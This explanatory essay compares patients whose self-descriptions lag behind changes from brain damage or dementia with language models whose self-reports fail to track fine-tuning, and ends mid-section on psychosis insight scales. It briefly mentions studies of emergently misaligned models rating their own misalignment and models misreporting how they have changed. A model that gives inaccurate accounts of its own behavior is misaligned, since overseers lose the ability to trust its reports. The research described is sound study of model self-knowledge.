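# When a system's self-model fails to track its changed behavior

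## What a self-model is and how it can be out of date

People can describe their own character and abilities, and so can language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Brain damage, disease or further training can change how a person or a model behaves without changing that description. A patient known as R suffered extensive brain damage from an infection in 1980. Decades later, he rated himself as introverted on a standard personality questionnaire, while his mother and sister rated him as more extraverted on the same questionnaire. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) reports his family's view that R's description of himself better fits the reserved man they knew before the illness.

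Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, describe something similar in a language model. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on records of its own answers so that it would learn to predict how readily it says yes. The training also changed how it answered, and the new model "partly describes the model it used to be". The causes differ, since R has severe amnesia and retains little of what he has done since 1980, whereas Llama learned the older description directly from its training data.

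### Self-models, self-reports and unawareness

A self-model is the information a system uses to describe or predict its own behavior. The term does not imply that the system is conscious. A self-report is a statement by a person or model about their own traits, abilities or behavior. Self-reports are the usual evidence about a self-model, but they are imperfect because a person may conceal what they know and a model's training may discourage certain answers.

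Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own deficit or illness, caused by brain damage or disease. The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word in 1914 for patients who did not know that one side of their body was paralyzed, and clinicians now apply it to many other losses. R has anosognosia for his loss of smell. Blindfolded, he could not identify a lemon held under his nose. Once the blindfold came off, he said he could smell it, explaining, "I guess sight makes things easier." But he called himself a "normal person with a bad memory", so he was more aware of his memory loss than of his loss of smell.

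Psychiatrists more often speak of clinical insight, a patient's recognition of their illness, its symptoms and their need for treatment. This requires more than noticing a change, since someone may agree that they hear voices and still reject both the diagnosis and the medication.

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) apply the neurological term "anosognosia" to language models. They note that anosognosia follows damage to a capacity for self-monitoring that once worked, whereas language models probably never developed one.

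### How training changes a model

A language model computes its answers using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the model on a vast body of text. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on much less data and for a narrower purpose.

Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) used both to teach a small Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. Agarwal had the model write recipes for 900 dishes, replaced every banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, and trained the model to produce the corrected versions. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own answers. Here the model wrote several recipes for each dish, a scoring rule gave each recipe credit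 for every banned ingredient it left out, and training made recipes like the higher-scoring ones more likely. No training prompt mentioned a ban. On 100 new dishes, each method raised the share of ingredient lists free of all five from 4% to about 90%.

Fine-tuning can also change behavior unintentionally. A company might train a customer-support model on ordinary dialogue and find that it now refuses fewer harmful requests. The training data would not describe this change, so the model would have no description of it to repeat.

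Both of Agarwal's methods used an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model while its original weights stay fixed. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If a layer of the original network computes *Wx* from an input *x*, the adapted layer computes *Wx* + *BAx*. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, which are long, thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 (the rank Agarwal used) adds about 65,000. Adapters are useful for studying self-reports because researchers can remove them and question the unaltered model as often as they like.

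As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict one piece of information from them, such as whether the upcoming recipe will contain butter. Its accuracy means little without a baseline. Agarwal's best probe predicted the omission of individual ingredients with 83.8% accuracy, but always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient, without using the activations, reached 77.4%. Even a probe that easily beats its baseline shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not use it.

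### Four measurements and a yardstick

To tell whether a self-model has kept up with a change, one needs four quantities:

- B0, the behavior before the change
- B1, the behavior after it
- S0, the self-report before the change
- S1, the self-report after it

Researchers already compute parts of this. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) score how far a model complies with harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, then subtract the original model's score from the fine-tuned model's to get B1 − B0. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models rated their own misalignment, roughly their tendency to be harmful, dishonest or unhelpful, at 0.04 on average before fine-tuning (S0) and 0.67 after training on misaligned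 trivia answers (S1). This is a large increase, but without a behavioral measure on the same scale, nobody can tell whether it was too large or too small for the change in behavior.

The two pairs combine into a ratio, the reported share of the change:

(S1 − S0) / (B1 − B0)

The reported share is a measure devised for this comparison of patients and models, not an established clinical or technical one. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model toward risk, as researchers have done in experiments, and its rate of risky choices rises from 30% to 80%. Its self-reported rate was 30% before training and is 35% afterward. The self-report moved 5 points while the behavior moved 50, so the reported share is 5/50, or 0.1. A share of 1 means the report moved as far as the behavior did, 0 means it did not move, and a negative value means it moved in the opposite direction.

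Checking whether the self-report is accurate after the change is not enough, as the invented cases below show. All of them have the same change in behavior. The discrepancy score is the self-report minus the measured behavior.

| Invented case | B0 | B1 | S0 | S1 | Discrepancy after the change (S1 − B1) | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely moves its estimate | 30 | 80 | 30 | 35 | −45 | 0.1 |
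| Always answers 80% | 30 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Always estimates 20 points too low | 30 | 80 | 10 | 60 | −20 | 1 |
| Moves its estimate the wrong way | 30 | 80 | 30 | 20 | −60 | −0.2 |

The model that always answers 80% scores perfectly after training only because its behavior happened to change to match that answer, which was badly wrong before. The model that always guesses 20 points too low is wrong both before and after training, but its guess changes by the same amount as its behavior.

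The ratio needs both measures on one scale, and it becomes unstable when behavior has hardly changed, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also does not show why a report changed. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a self-report faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They use the word introspection only for reports that are both. Training could change a model's behavior and its self-description by separate routes, and the reported share would still be near 1.

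For patients, the harder problem is usually that S0 does not exist, because few people fill in a personality questionnaire shortly before a brain infection. In R's case, the questionnaires supply S1 and his relatives' view of B1, and the family's memories stand in for B0. Researchers therefore have to infer that he is describing a former self from the similarity between S1 and what others remember, though his amnesia makes this plausible. With a model, researchers can keep the original weights and measure B0 and S0 at any time.

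Researchers can also ask the original and altered versions of a model the same question (how often do you take the risky option?) and compare the answers themselves, so the altered model needs no knowledge of its past. Asking the altered model how it has changed is a harder test, because the answer depends on its former state as well as its present one. Yoshida and colleagues asked fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in some area. The models were right 12.9% of the time, while guessing would give 33.3%.

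### Four ways a self-report can miss a change

A low reported share can have several causes, which call for different remedies. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a sincere but second-hand self-description, an invented one and a consistent misreport can all produce the same transcript. Telling them apart requires further evidence, such as a probe, a report from before the change, or the same question asked about someone else.

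A self-model can be out of date because it was not updated when behavior changed. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) reviews the hypothesis that memory loss keeps patients with Alzheimer's disease from adding new information about their performance, so they rely on older knowledge of what they could do. *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease*, also a review, likewise describes patients who judge their present abilities by those they had before the illness. *Authenticity and brain health* raises a similar difficulty for frontotemporal dementia, which can alter personality.

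Atkinson and colleagues appear to have produced the same state in a model. They trained a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion weights to choose between products on behalf of 100 invented characters, each with randomly generated preferences over five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. Early in training, the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated preferences correlated at only about 0.25 with its own choices. With more training of the same kind, the correlation between its stated preferences and its choices rose to 0.83. The early result is consistent with stated preferences that lagged behind the model's choices, but it doesn't prove this, because stated preferences that had shifted in some unrelated direction would produce an equally low correlation.

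**The self-model was updated wrongly.** Smaller versions of Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion weights, learned the trained choices well, but their self-reports were clearly negatively correlated with those choices. The trained preferences were random, so self-reports that training hadn't changed should on average show almost no correlation with them. The negative correlation suggests that training changed the self-reports in the wrong direction rather than leaving them out of date.

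**A system can contain information about a change that its self-report leaves out.** Some patients who deny that an arm is paralyzed still make excuses to avoid tasks that need two hands. Izawa and colleagues looked for an equivalent in models after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. The models could not reliably report whether they had been quantized. However, a probe on their activations distinguished the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions almost perfectly from the first altered layer through the middle layers. Its accuracy dropped in the final third of the network but stayed above 80%.

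"Registered" somewhat overstates that result, because three versions with different weights will produce slightly different activations from the same prompt, and a classifier can detect the difference even if nothing else in the network responds to it. An adapter trained to report the precision was always right for the quantization method used in training and failed on others. It seems to have learned to recognize particular traces without gaining a general sense of being degraded.

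It is unclear whether Agarwal's recipe models have outdated self-models. After training, the models avoided all five ingredients most of the time, but they named fewer of them when asked what they would avoid that a traditional chef would use. The average fell from 0.48 of the five ingredients before training to 0.16 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.07 after reinforcement learning. Their self-models could have changed in the wrong direction, or the models may have lost the habit of mentioning ingredients such as butter, since the reward penalized the words themselves regardless of who was supposed to be cooking. The trained models also named these ingredients less often when asked what a professional chef would use, with the share of dishes for which they named at least one falling from 93% to 36% and then 14%. If they did lose the habit, their lists are poor evidence about their self-models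 either way.

A model may answer a question about itself from general knowledge of how AI systems behave, rather than from knowledge specific to itself. Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions and asked them to predict their own behavior. The predictions correlated with the measured behavior at 0.24. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28, so asking models about themselves did not produce better predictions.

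Some of these answers are close to a learned script. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning made a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, roughly 200 times more likely to complete "As an AI language model, I don't have" with a word such as "feelings". A model can learn a sentence like that from its training examples without having any information about its own workings. If later training changes how such a model acts, its self-description may well stay the same, and the reported share will be near zero, just as it would be for a model with an outdated self-model. But such a model never had an accurate description of its earlier behavior. One way to distinguish the two cases is to ask the original model to describe itself. If its self-description, S0, already bore no relation to its behavior, B0, the later training did not cause the failure.

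## Patients who describe themselves as they were before

### Patients who did not know they were blind or paralyzed

Seneca told a friend about a woman who suddenly lost her sight and kept asking her keeper to take her out because the house was dark. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* places her at the start of a record that includes two physicians, von Monakow in 1885 and Anton in 1899, who described patients unaware of blindness caused by brain disease. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* notes that Anton also described unawareness of deafness.

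Doctors now call unawareness of this kind of blindness Anton's syndrome. It follows damage to the visual areas or pathways on both sides of the brain. The eyes can be healthy, and *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* notes that the pupils may still react to light. Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, describe an 83-year-old woman who had strokes in both occipital lobes. She walked into objects, denied that anything was wrong with her sight and gave invented accounts of her surroundings.

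The two patients for whom Babinski coined the word anosognosia had strokes in the right half of the brain and paralysis on the left side of the body. According to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, he wrote that they "were unaware of or seemed to be unaware" of the paralysis. The qualification mattered to him because he thought some patients might be protecting themselves by denying a paralysis they knew about, as Gainotti (2026) explains in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia*.

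Babinski also coined the term anosodiaphoria for indifference toward a deficit. Such patients may admit that a limb is weak without seeming to mind. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* describes one of them alongside two patients who were less aware. One man denied any difficulty on his left side. Another could not understand why nobody helped him get up to walk, and when a doctor asked whether he could move his left hand, he took hold of it with his right and shook it. The third patient said nothing about her arm until the doctor pressed her. Then she agreed that it didn't move well, adding, "but anyway I'm not left-handed." She might have answered a questionnaire about what she could do with the arm fairly accurately. Her self-report had followed the change, at least under questioning, but she showed no concern about it.

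Denials like these are weak evidence for an outdated self-model. A patient who says she can see may be relying on what was true last year or mistaking mental images for sight, and her answer would be the same either way. Personality is more informative because it has many traits. Researchers can compare a patient's self-description with profiles of the person before the illness and now.

### Personality before and after dementia

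Frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal and temporal lobes and often changes personality before it does much harm to memory. In Alzheimer's disease, memory usually fails first and personality tends to change less. In *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005) compared 12 patients with the frontal form of frontotemporal dementia, 10 with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy older adults.

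All of them rated their current personality on the Interpersonal Adjectives Scales, which measure eight social traits arranged around two axes, dominance and warmth. A close relative of each patient, most often the spouse, completed the same questionnaire twice, first describing the patient now and then describing the patient before the illness. Relatives of the healthy adults rated them as they were now and as they had been before retirement or five years earlier. Scores are T scores, where 50 is the average for people of the same sex and 10 points is one standard deviation.

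The table shows the average self-rating minus each of the relatives' ratings. A figure near zero under "earlier" means patients described themselves much as their relatives remembered them.

| Trait | Frontotemporal: self minus current | Frontotemporal: self minus earlier | Alzheimer's: self minus current | Alzheimer's: self minus earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured, dominant | +8.9 | −7.1 | +6.1 | −10.8 |
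| Arrogant, calculating | +0.2 | −0.7 | +8.8 | +6.1 |
| Cold-hearted | −15.5 | −4.8 | +0.3 | −5.7 |
| Aloof, introverted | −20.7 | +1.3 | −3.1 | +3.6 |
| Unassured, submissive | −15.4 | +1.2 | −12.3 | +0.5 |
| Unassuming, ingenuous | −5.2 | −7.0 | −9.5 | −2.7 |
| Warm, agreeable | +12.3 | +4.9 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Gregarious, extraverted | +18.8 | −2.6 | +8.8 | +0.7 |

The result is clearest for aloofness. Relatives of the patients with frontotemporal dementia reported an average rise of 21.9 points, more than two standard deviations, but the patients rated themselves only 1.3 points above the earlier level. If we substitute the relatives' earlier rating for the missing S0, the reported share of the change is about 0.06. The same calculation gives 0.07 for submissiveness and 0.12 for gregariousness.

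Rankin and colleagues count the patients' self-ratings as closer to their earlier personality than to their current one on six of the eight traits. Five of the six are clear, but dominance is doubtful. On that trait, the self-ratings were 8.9 points from the current level and 7.1 from the earlier one, and the researchers' own rule treats distances within two points of each other as a tie.

Flattery could explain some of this. The disease had made the patients colder, more withdrawn and less sure of themselves, so an outdated self-image and a flattering one would err in the same direction. The patients even rated themselves as less cold-hearted than their relatives remembered them being before the illness, which looks more like flattery than an outdated self-image. But flattery doesn't explain why their self-ratings for aloofness and submissiveness were so close to the earlier levels. Random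 answers, which the researchers considered because these patients can be apathetic or disorganized, wouldn't explain it either.

The patients with Alzheimer's disease were harder to classify. Their self-ratings were closer to their earlier personality on four traits, closer to their current one on two, and tied on two. Relatives reported that the patients' dominance had fallen by 16.9 points, and the self-ratings reflected 10.8 points of that, a reported share of about 0.64. Relatives also reported that submissiveness had risen by 12.8 points, but the self-ratings reflected almost none of it. This is odd, since the questionnaire treats dominance and submissiveness as opposite ends of one axis. With only ten patients, some of this pattern may be due to chance. The healthy adults' self-ratings were closer to their current personality on four traits and tied on the other four.

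All these figures are group averages, and individuals varied widely. In frontotemporal dementia, the gap between self-rated and current aloofness had a standard deviation of 18.5 points. The averages therefore don't show that each patient's description matched their own past.

Later work on frontotemporal dementia also suggests that patients describe themselves as they were before the illness. In *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease*, patients rated their own empathic concern, or sympathy for others. Self-awareness was poorest in patients with the behavioral form of frontotemporal dementia and in those with semantic variant primary progressive aphasia, a related disease in which people lose the meanings of words. These two groups' self-ratings averaged 0.25 points below what relatives remembered from before the illness. Healthy people's self-ratings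 were no closer to relatives' estimates of them five years earlier.

*Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* compares patients' own reports of how much their behavior had changed with reports from relatives or other informants. For 15 patients with the behavioral form of frontotemporal dementia, the median increase in apathy was 1 point according to the patients and 38 according to the informants. For disinhibition, the figures were 0 and 19. The patients did report some increase in problems with planning and organizing, but far less than the informants did (8 points against 41).

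Many researchers no longer ask patients to describe themselves. In *Functional Impairment in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, informants filled in the personality questionnaire because clinicians generally regard these patients' self-reports as unreliable. This is sensible for describing a patient's personality, but without the self-report, researchers can't tell whether the patient's self-model is out of date.

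Tolea and Galvin (2020), in *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status*, warn that relatives asked about a patient's lifelong personality also often describe the person before the disease. In their 79 pairs, most of them with some cognitive impairment, agreement between patient and informant was modest, at 0.40 to 0.49 for extraversion, openness and agreeableness, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Rankin and colleagues reduced this problem by asking relatives to rate the present and the past separately, though the ratings of the past still depended on memory.

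### K.R. and the petrified self

K.R., a former high school guidance counselor, was 76 and had severe Alzheimer's disease. She could not name a pencil, sometimes believed that her late husband was alive, and scored 9 out of 30 on a standard test of mental function. In *Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia*, Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003) asked her whether each trait on a list described her. When they asked again two weeks later, she gave much the same answers, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two sessions.

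K.R.'s answers did not match how others saw her. They correlated at 0.31 with her daughter's ratings of her and at −0.11 with her caregiver's, neither reliably different from zero. Her family said that her personality had changed dramatically during the illness. Klein and colleagues then asked the daughter to rate K.R. as she had been before it. K.R.'s answers correlated at 0.59 with those ratings and at 0.79 with the son-in-law's ratings of her earlier personality. Klein and colleagues did not test whether 0.59 is reliably higher than 0.31, so the argument depends largely on the son-in-law's ratings.

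They also checked whether K.R. could learn about anyone else. Her ratings of her daughter, whom she had known long before the illness, correlated at 0.65 with the daughter's self-ratings. She had known her caregiver for two and a half years, all since her dementia began, and her ratings of him correlated at only 0.18 with his self-ratings. For two healthy women of about her age in the same home, who had known him for about as long, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.68. K.R. seems to have kept what she knew about people's characters, including her own, but lost the ability to add to it.

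In 2009, Mograbi, Brown and Morris called this kind of outdated self-image the "petrified self". Lenzoni and colleagues attribute the missing updates to damage in the hippocampus and nearby structures, which form new memories. In one experiment they review, patients with Alzheimer's disease predicted their scores more accurately after taking a memory test than before it, but an hour later their predictions were as inaccurate as before the test.

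The "petrified" metaphor suggests something more rigid than was intended. It refers to what patients say about themselves when asked. People with mild dementia can still tell a coherent life story, and they worry more than healthy people do about whether they are still the same person. Other aspects of the self, such as awareness of one's own body, may last into the final stages of dementia.

Group studies of Alzheimer's disease only partly support the idea. *Sense of identity in advanced Alzheimer's dementia* (2013) reports that 16 patients described themselves consistently over two weeks and showed some signs of not updating what they knew. *Perspective taking to assess self-personality* (Ruby, Collette and D'Argembeau, 2009) found that patients with mild disease judged their own traits less accurately than healthy people did. Brain scans during the task showed activity in a region earlier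 studies had linked to judgments of familiarity. Patients may therefore have been choosing the traits that felt familiar, although the region could be active for other reasons.

A study by Jedidi and colleagues, cited in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016), goes against the theory. Patients with early Alzheimer's disease rated their current personality, and their ratings differed significantly from their relatives' ratings of both the present and the past. Outdated self-descriptions should have matched the relatives' ratings of the past. The patients also reported about as much change over the previous ten years as healthy people did. Rankin's mixed results suggest a way to reconcile this study with the theory, because patients who recognize some changes and miss others will have an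 overall profile that fits neither period.

### K.C., who knew what he had become

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, the recollection of particular events in one's life, from semantic memory, general knowledge that one can have without recalling when one learned it. If people learn what they are like by remembering what they have done, a patient without episodic memory should be unable to update an old self-description.

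K.C. described his personality as it was after his brain injury. A motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides, and afterward he could not recollect any event from his life, old or new. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that his personality also changed, from thrill-seeking and extroverted to friendly but rather reserved. More than ten years after the accident, the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him to rate himself on a list of traits. His ratings matched his mother's description of him at that time, not her description of him before the accident.

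K.C. could not recall any occasion on which he had been reserved, yet he knew that he was. An up-to-date self-model therefore does not require conscious memories of the events that would justify it. Amnesia may have contributed to patient R's outdated description of himself, but the case for blaming it is weaker because K.C. learned about his new personality despite severe amnesia.

K.C. also described his former self as thrill-seeking and extroverted, according to *Memory as Social Glue*. He could describe both personalities, although he needed to know only the present one to describe himself accurately. He may have learned some of this from his family.

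Other patients help show which parts of self-knowledge survive without episodic memory. *The multiplicity of self* (Klein and Gangi) describes W.J., a student who temporarily forgot her first term at college after a head injury. She could still describe her college personality, which differed from her personality in high school. She had learned about it before the injury, so her case shows only that people can use such knowledge without recalling its source. D.B.'s case, in which he lost all episodic memory when his heart stopped, has the same limit. His self-ratings correlated at 0.64 with his daughter's ratings of him, but the paper reports no change in his personality that he would have needed to learn about.

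R.J., a 21-year-old autistic man, tells us more about learning because he had probably never been able to recall events normally. Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2004) report in *On the Acquisition of Knowledge About Personality Traits* that his self-ratings correlated at 0.56 with his mother's ratings of him, compared with 0.50 for other mothers and sons. He seems to have built an ordinary description of himself with very little access to the events it was based on.

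### Why K.C. kept up and K.R. did not

Klein (2013), in *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge*, attributes the difference to semantic memory. On this account, people store summaries such as "I am usually stubborn" and revise them with each new experience, without recalling earlier experiences. K.C.'s semantic memory was largely intact, so he could keep revising his summaries, but K.R. could not because hers was badly damaged. Klein accepts that unconscious traces of particular events might still help form the summaries, and says current methods cannot settle the matter.

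K.C.'s case is enough to refute the claim that updating always requires recollection, but comparing him with K.R. gives much weaker evidence about what updating does require. Besides semantic memory, they differed in age, disease and the extent of their brain damage, and any of these differences could explain why one updated and the other did not. Such cases also can't show how common either outcome is, because researchers tend to write up the patients who surprise them.

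Frontotemporal dementia is a problem for any explanation based on memory alone. Juskenaite and colleagues point out that these patients have no major memory loss early on, yet are usually unaware of dramatic changes in their personality. Patients with early Alzheimer's disease have much worse memories but judge their own traits more accurately.

Juskenaite and colleagues propose that people can also rate themselves without consulting stored self-knowledge, through what they call introspective computation. For example, people asked whether they are independent imagine facing a problem and notice whether they feel inclined to solve it alone. This would explain K.C.'s accuracy, because his inclinations had changed along with his behavior. The researchers suggest that K.R. could still imagine what she would do but no longer understood how other people would see it, so she did not judge herself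 worse for it. Their proposal doesn't explain why she failed to learn her caregiver's traits, since people cannot consult their own inclinations to find out what someone else is like. Klein's account explains both failures, though a patient as ill as K.R. could easily have had two separate problems.

Juskenaite and colleagues describe a study that could separate the two explanations. Researchers would test patients soon after their personality changed, before they had time to learn about the change. If the patients rated themselves accurately, stored knowledge could not be the reason. In 2016, Juskenaite and colleagues knew of no such study.

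## How clinicians measure insight

Klein and colleagues questioned K.R. twice, two weeks apart, and collected ratings from several people around her. But staff on a stroke ward need an answer within minutes, and researchers running a drug trial need scores they can compare across hospitals, so clinicians have developed short interviews and questionnaires. Most of these compare only what patients now say about themselves (S1) with an outside assessment of how they are now (B1).

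### Grading how readily a patient admits paralysis

In 1986, the neuropsychologist Edoardo Bisiach and his colleagues published the best-known scale for unawareness of paralysis. The examiner starts with a general question about the patient's complaints, then asks more specific ones until the patient mentions the paralysis. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) describes the scoring.

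| Score | When the patient acknowledges the paralysis |
|---|---|
| 0 | In reply to a general question about complaints |
| 1 | After a specific question about the strength of the limbs |
| 2 | Only after a neurological examination has demonstrated it |
| 3 | Never |

Researchers often treat a score of 2 or 3 as anosognosia. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* used this cutoff and limited its comparison group to patients who scored 0.

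The interview needs no equipment and suits patients who can't leave their beds. But a patient in severe pain may mention the pain first and score 1 despite knowing that the arm is paralyzed. Another may admit that the arm moves badly but blame arthritis, an answer that some researchers score as 1.5. Repeating the interview can also teach patients what the examiner expects to hear, so their scores can improve without any change in awareness. Awareness can also come and go within a few minutes.

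*Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* points out that interviews also depend on language, which damage to the left hemisphere often impairs. A later test, the VATA-M, uses drawings of eight tasks that need both hands and four that need both legs. Patients mark on a four-point visual scale how well they could do each task. A caregiver rates the patient on the same tasks, and the difference between the two scores measures unawareness. The test also includes actions that nobody could perform, to catch patients who answer without understanding. In a group of 33 patients with left-hemisphere damage, 40% showed signs of unawareness on this test, more than verbal interviews had suggested.

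Beccherle and colleagues report that 15% to 54% of patients have this kind of unawareness after right-hemisphere damage, depending on how it is measured. The figure also depends on when patients are tested, because the unawareness often fades within weeks of a stroke.

### Subtracting one rating from another

A brain injury can leave someone wrong about dozens of their own abilities. Clinicians usually measure this by having the patient and someone who knows the patient fill in the same questionnaire, then subtracting one total from the other. Prigatano and Sherer's *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases* (2020) identifies two questionnaires as the most common and best validated for this purpose.

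The Patient Competency Rating Scale lists 30 abilities, such as understanding new instructions, remembering things and controlling one's temper. Each gets a rating from 1 ("can't do") to 5 ("can do with ease"), so totals run from 30 to 150. Suppose a man with a brain injury rates himself 5 on six items and 4 on the other 24, for a total of 126. His wife rates him 4 on twelve items and 3 on the other eighteen, for a total of 102. His discrepancy score is 126 − 102 = 24, or 0.8 points per item.

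Whether 24 is a lot depends on the cut-off. Early work suggested that 9 or 10 points might indicate a clinically important loss of awareness, while Prigatano and Sherer think 20 classifies patients more clearly. In a Spanish sample, 40% of patients rated themselves at least 5 points higher than their relatives did. A more recent study with a 20-point cut-off found unawareness in 20% of patients. The samples also differed, so the cut-off may not explain the whole gap, but 5 points is a very low cut-off. A patient can reach it by rating themselves one point higher than their relative does on five of the 30 items, and any two people answering honestly could differ by that much.

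The subtraction also assumes that the relative is right. The invented cases below add a therapist's rating, which we can suppose to be accurate.

| Invented case | Patient | Relative | Therapist | Patient minus relative | Patient minus therapist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient overestimates | 126 | 102 | 102 | +24 | +24 |
| Patient and relative both overestimate | 126 | 124 | 102 | +2 | +24 |
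| Relative underestimates | 102 | 78 | 102 | +24 | 0 |
| Patient's errors cancel out | 102 | 102 | 102 | 0 | 0 |

A relative who rates a patient too hopefully can completely hide his unawareness, and an exhausted relative who rates him too harshly can make him seem unaware when he isn't. The total score can also hide a patient's own errors. If he rates his memory 12 points too high and his self-control 12 points too low, the errors cancel out and his total is perfect. Scoring groups of items separately would reveal these errors, but it wouldn't correct for the hopeful relative.

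The Awareness Questionnaire measures perceived change directly, with 17 items such as "How well can you concentrate now as compared to before your injury?" (quoted in *An Integrative Neuro-Psychotherapy Treatment to Foster the Adjustment in Acquired Brain Injury*). Each is answered on a scale from 1 ("much worse") to 5 ("much better"), so one can roughly calculate the reported share of the change without a questionnaire from before the injury. If the middle answer means no change, a total of 51 means no change overall. If a relative's answers then total 34 and the patient's total 48, the relative reports a decline of 17 points and the patient a decline of 3, so the reported share is 3/17, or about 0.18. Some patients say they are better than before the injury, which Prigatano and Sherer regard as a nearly certain sign of severe unawareness.

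Scores on the two questionnaires correlate only moderately, at 0.50 for patients' ratings of themselves, 0.62 for families' ratings and 0.69 for clinicians' ratings. Some disagreement is expected, since someone who has always had a poor memory could truthfully report poor memory on one and no change on the other. Still, a patient classified as unaware on one questionnaire may be classified as aware on the other.

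For dementia, researchers often use the Anosognosia Questionnaire-Dementia (AQ-D). According to *Resting-state networks and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, it has 30 questions about memory, everyday tasks, interests and mood, with answers from 0 ("never") to 3 ("always"). Because the AQ-D counts problems instead of abilities, clinicians subtract the patient's total from the caregiver's, the reverse of the order used for scales that count abilities. If a patient's answers total 18 and the caregiver's total 50, the score is 50 − 18 = 32. A high positive score again means poor awareness.

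The sign of a discrepancy score is easy to get wrong. *Awareness, apathy, and depression in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment* subtracts the patient's competency rating from the caregiver's, so negative scores mean poor awareness. *Neuropsychological correlates of reduced self-awareness of functional competency* describes the same subtraction but takes positive scores to mean poor awareness, so one of its two statements must be wrong. Studies also use different questionnaires. *Unawareness of deficits in mild cognitive impairment* found five studies that used discrepancy scores in people with mild memory or thinking problems, and no two used the same questionnaire.

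### Who should judge the patient

In *Assessing Anosognosia in Apraxia of Common Tool-Use With the VATA-NAT*, an experimenter tested patients who had trouble using everyday tools and then rated their tool use. The researchers didn't ask relatives for ratings because they thought relatives might be too upset to judge this well, or might not know what the patients could still do.

Clinical observation works well for scooping soup but less well for temper or tact, which a clinician may see for an hour a week and a spouse sees every day. In the brain-injury study that quotes the concentration question, the therapists' form of the Awareness Questionnaire had an internal consistency of 0.61, against 0.81 for patients and 0.83 for relatives. Internal consistency measures how closely the answers to different items are related, with a maximum of 1. The lower figure doesn't prove that the therapists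 were less accurate, but it gives no reason to treat their ratings as the truth.

Clinicians can also compare patients' estimates with their test results. *Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment* combined this comparison with the AQ-D and a clinician's rating based on separate interviews with the patient and caregiver. Using test results removes the relative's bias but covers only what tests can measure.

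There is some evidence that discrepancy scores work despite these problems. In a study of 80 outpatients with brain injuries, the Awareness Questionnaire and a clinician's structured interview agreed on the severity of unawareness in 80% to 84% of cases. In that interview, the clinician asks patients whether they have changed since the accident, then scores their awareness of impairments, awareness of the consequences and realism about goals, each from 0 to 3. Such close agreement would be surprising if discrepancy scores mostly reflected relatives' moods. *The Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale* recommends looking at the patient's own rating alongside the discrepancy score. A patient who rates himself near the maximum of 150 raises suspicion even if his wife rates him similarly.

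Clinicians cannot distinguish unawareness from denial by a discrepancy score alone, even an accurate one. Prigatano and Sherer describe unaware patients as bland or perplexed when they hear about their impairments. Patients in denial tend to get angry, call the tests unfair or try to end the conversation, because they are partly aware of the problem and frightened by it. Both groups rate themselves too highly. Prigatano and Sherer think this may be why measures of brain injury severity usually correlate only moderately with measures of unawareness, and they rely on interviews to tell the two groups apart.

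### Scales for psychosis

Relatives' ratings are less useful in psychosis, where the central question is often whether an experience, such as hearing a voice, comes from an illness. In 1990 the psychiatrist Anthony David proposed that insight has three overlapping dimensions: awareness of having a mental illness, the ability to recognize unusual experiences such as hallucinations as abnormal, and compliance with treatment. A patient can do well on one and badly on another. The expanded Schedule for the Assessment of Insight, an 11-item clinician's interview, scores all three.

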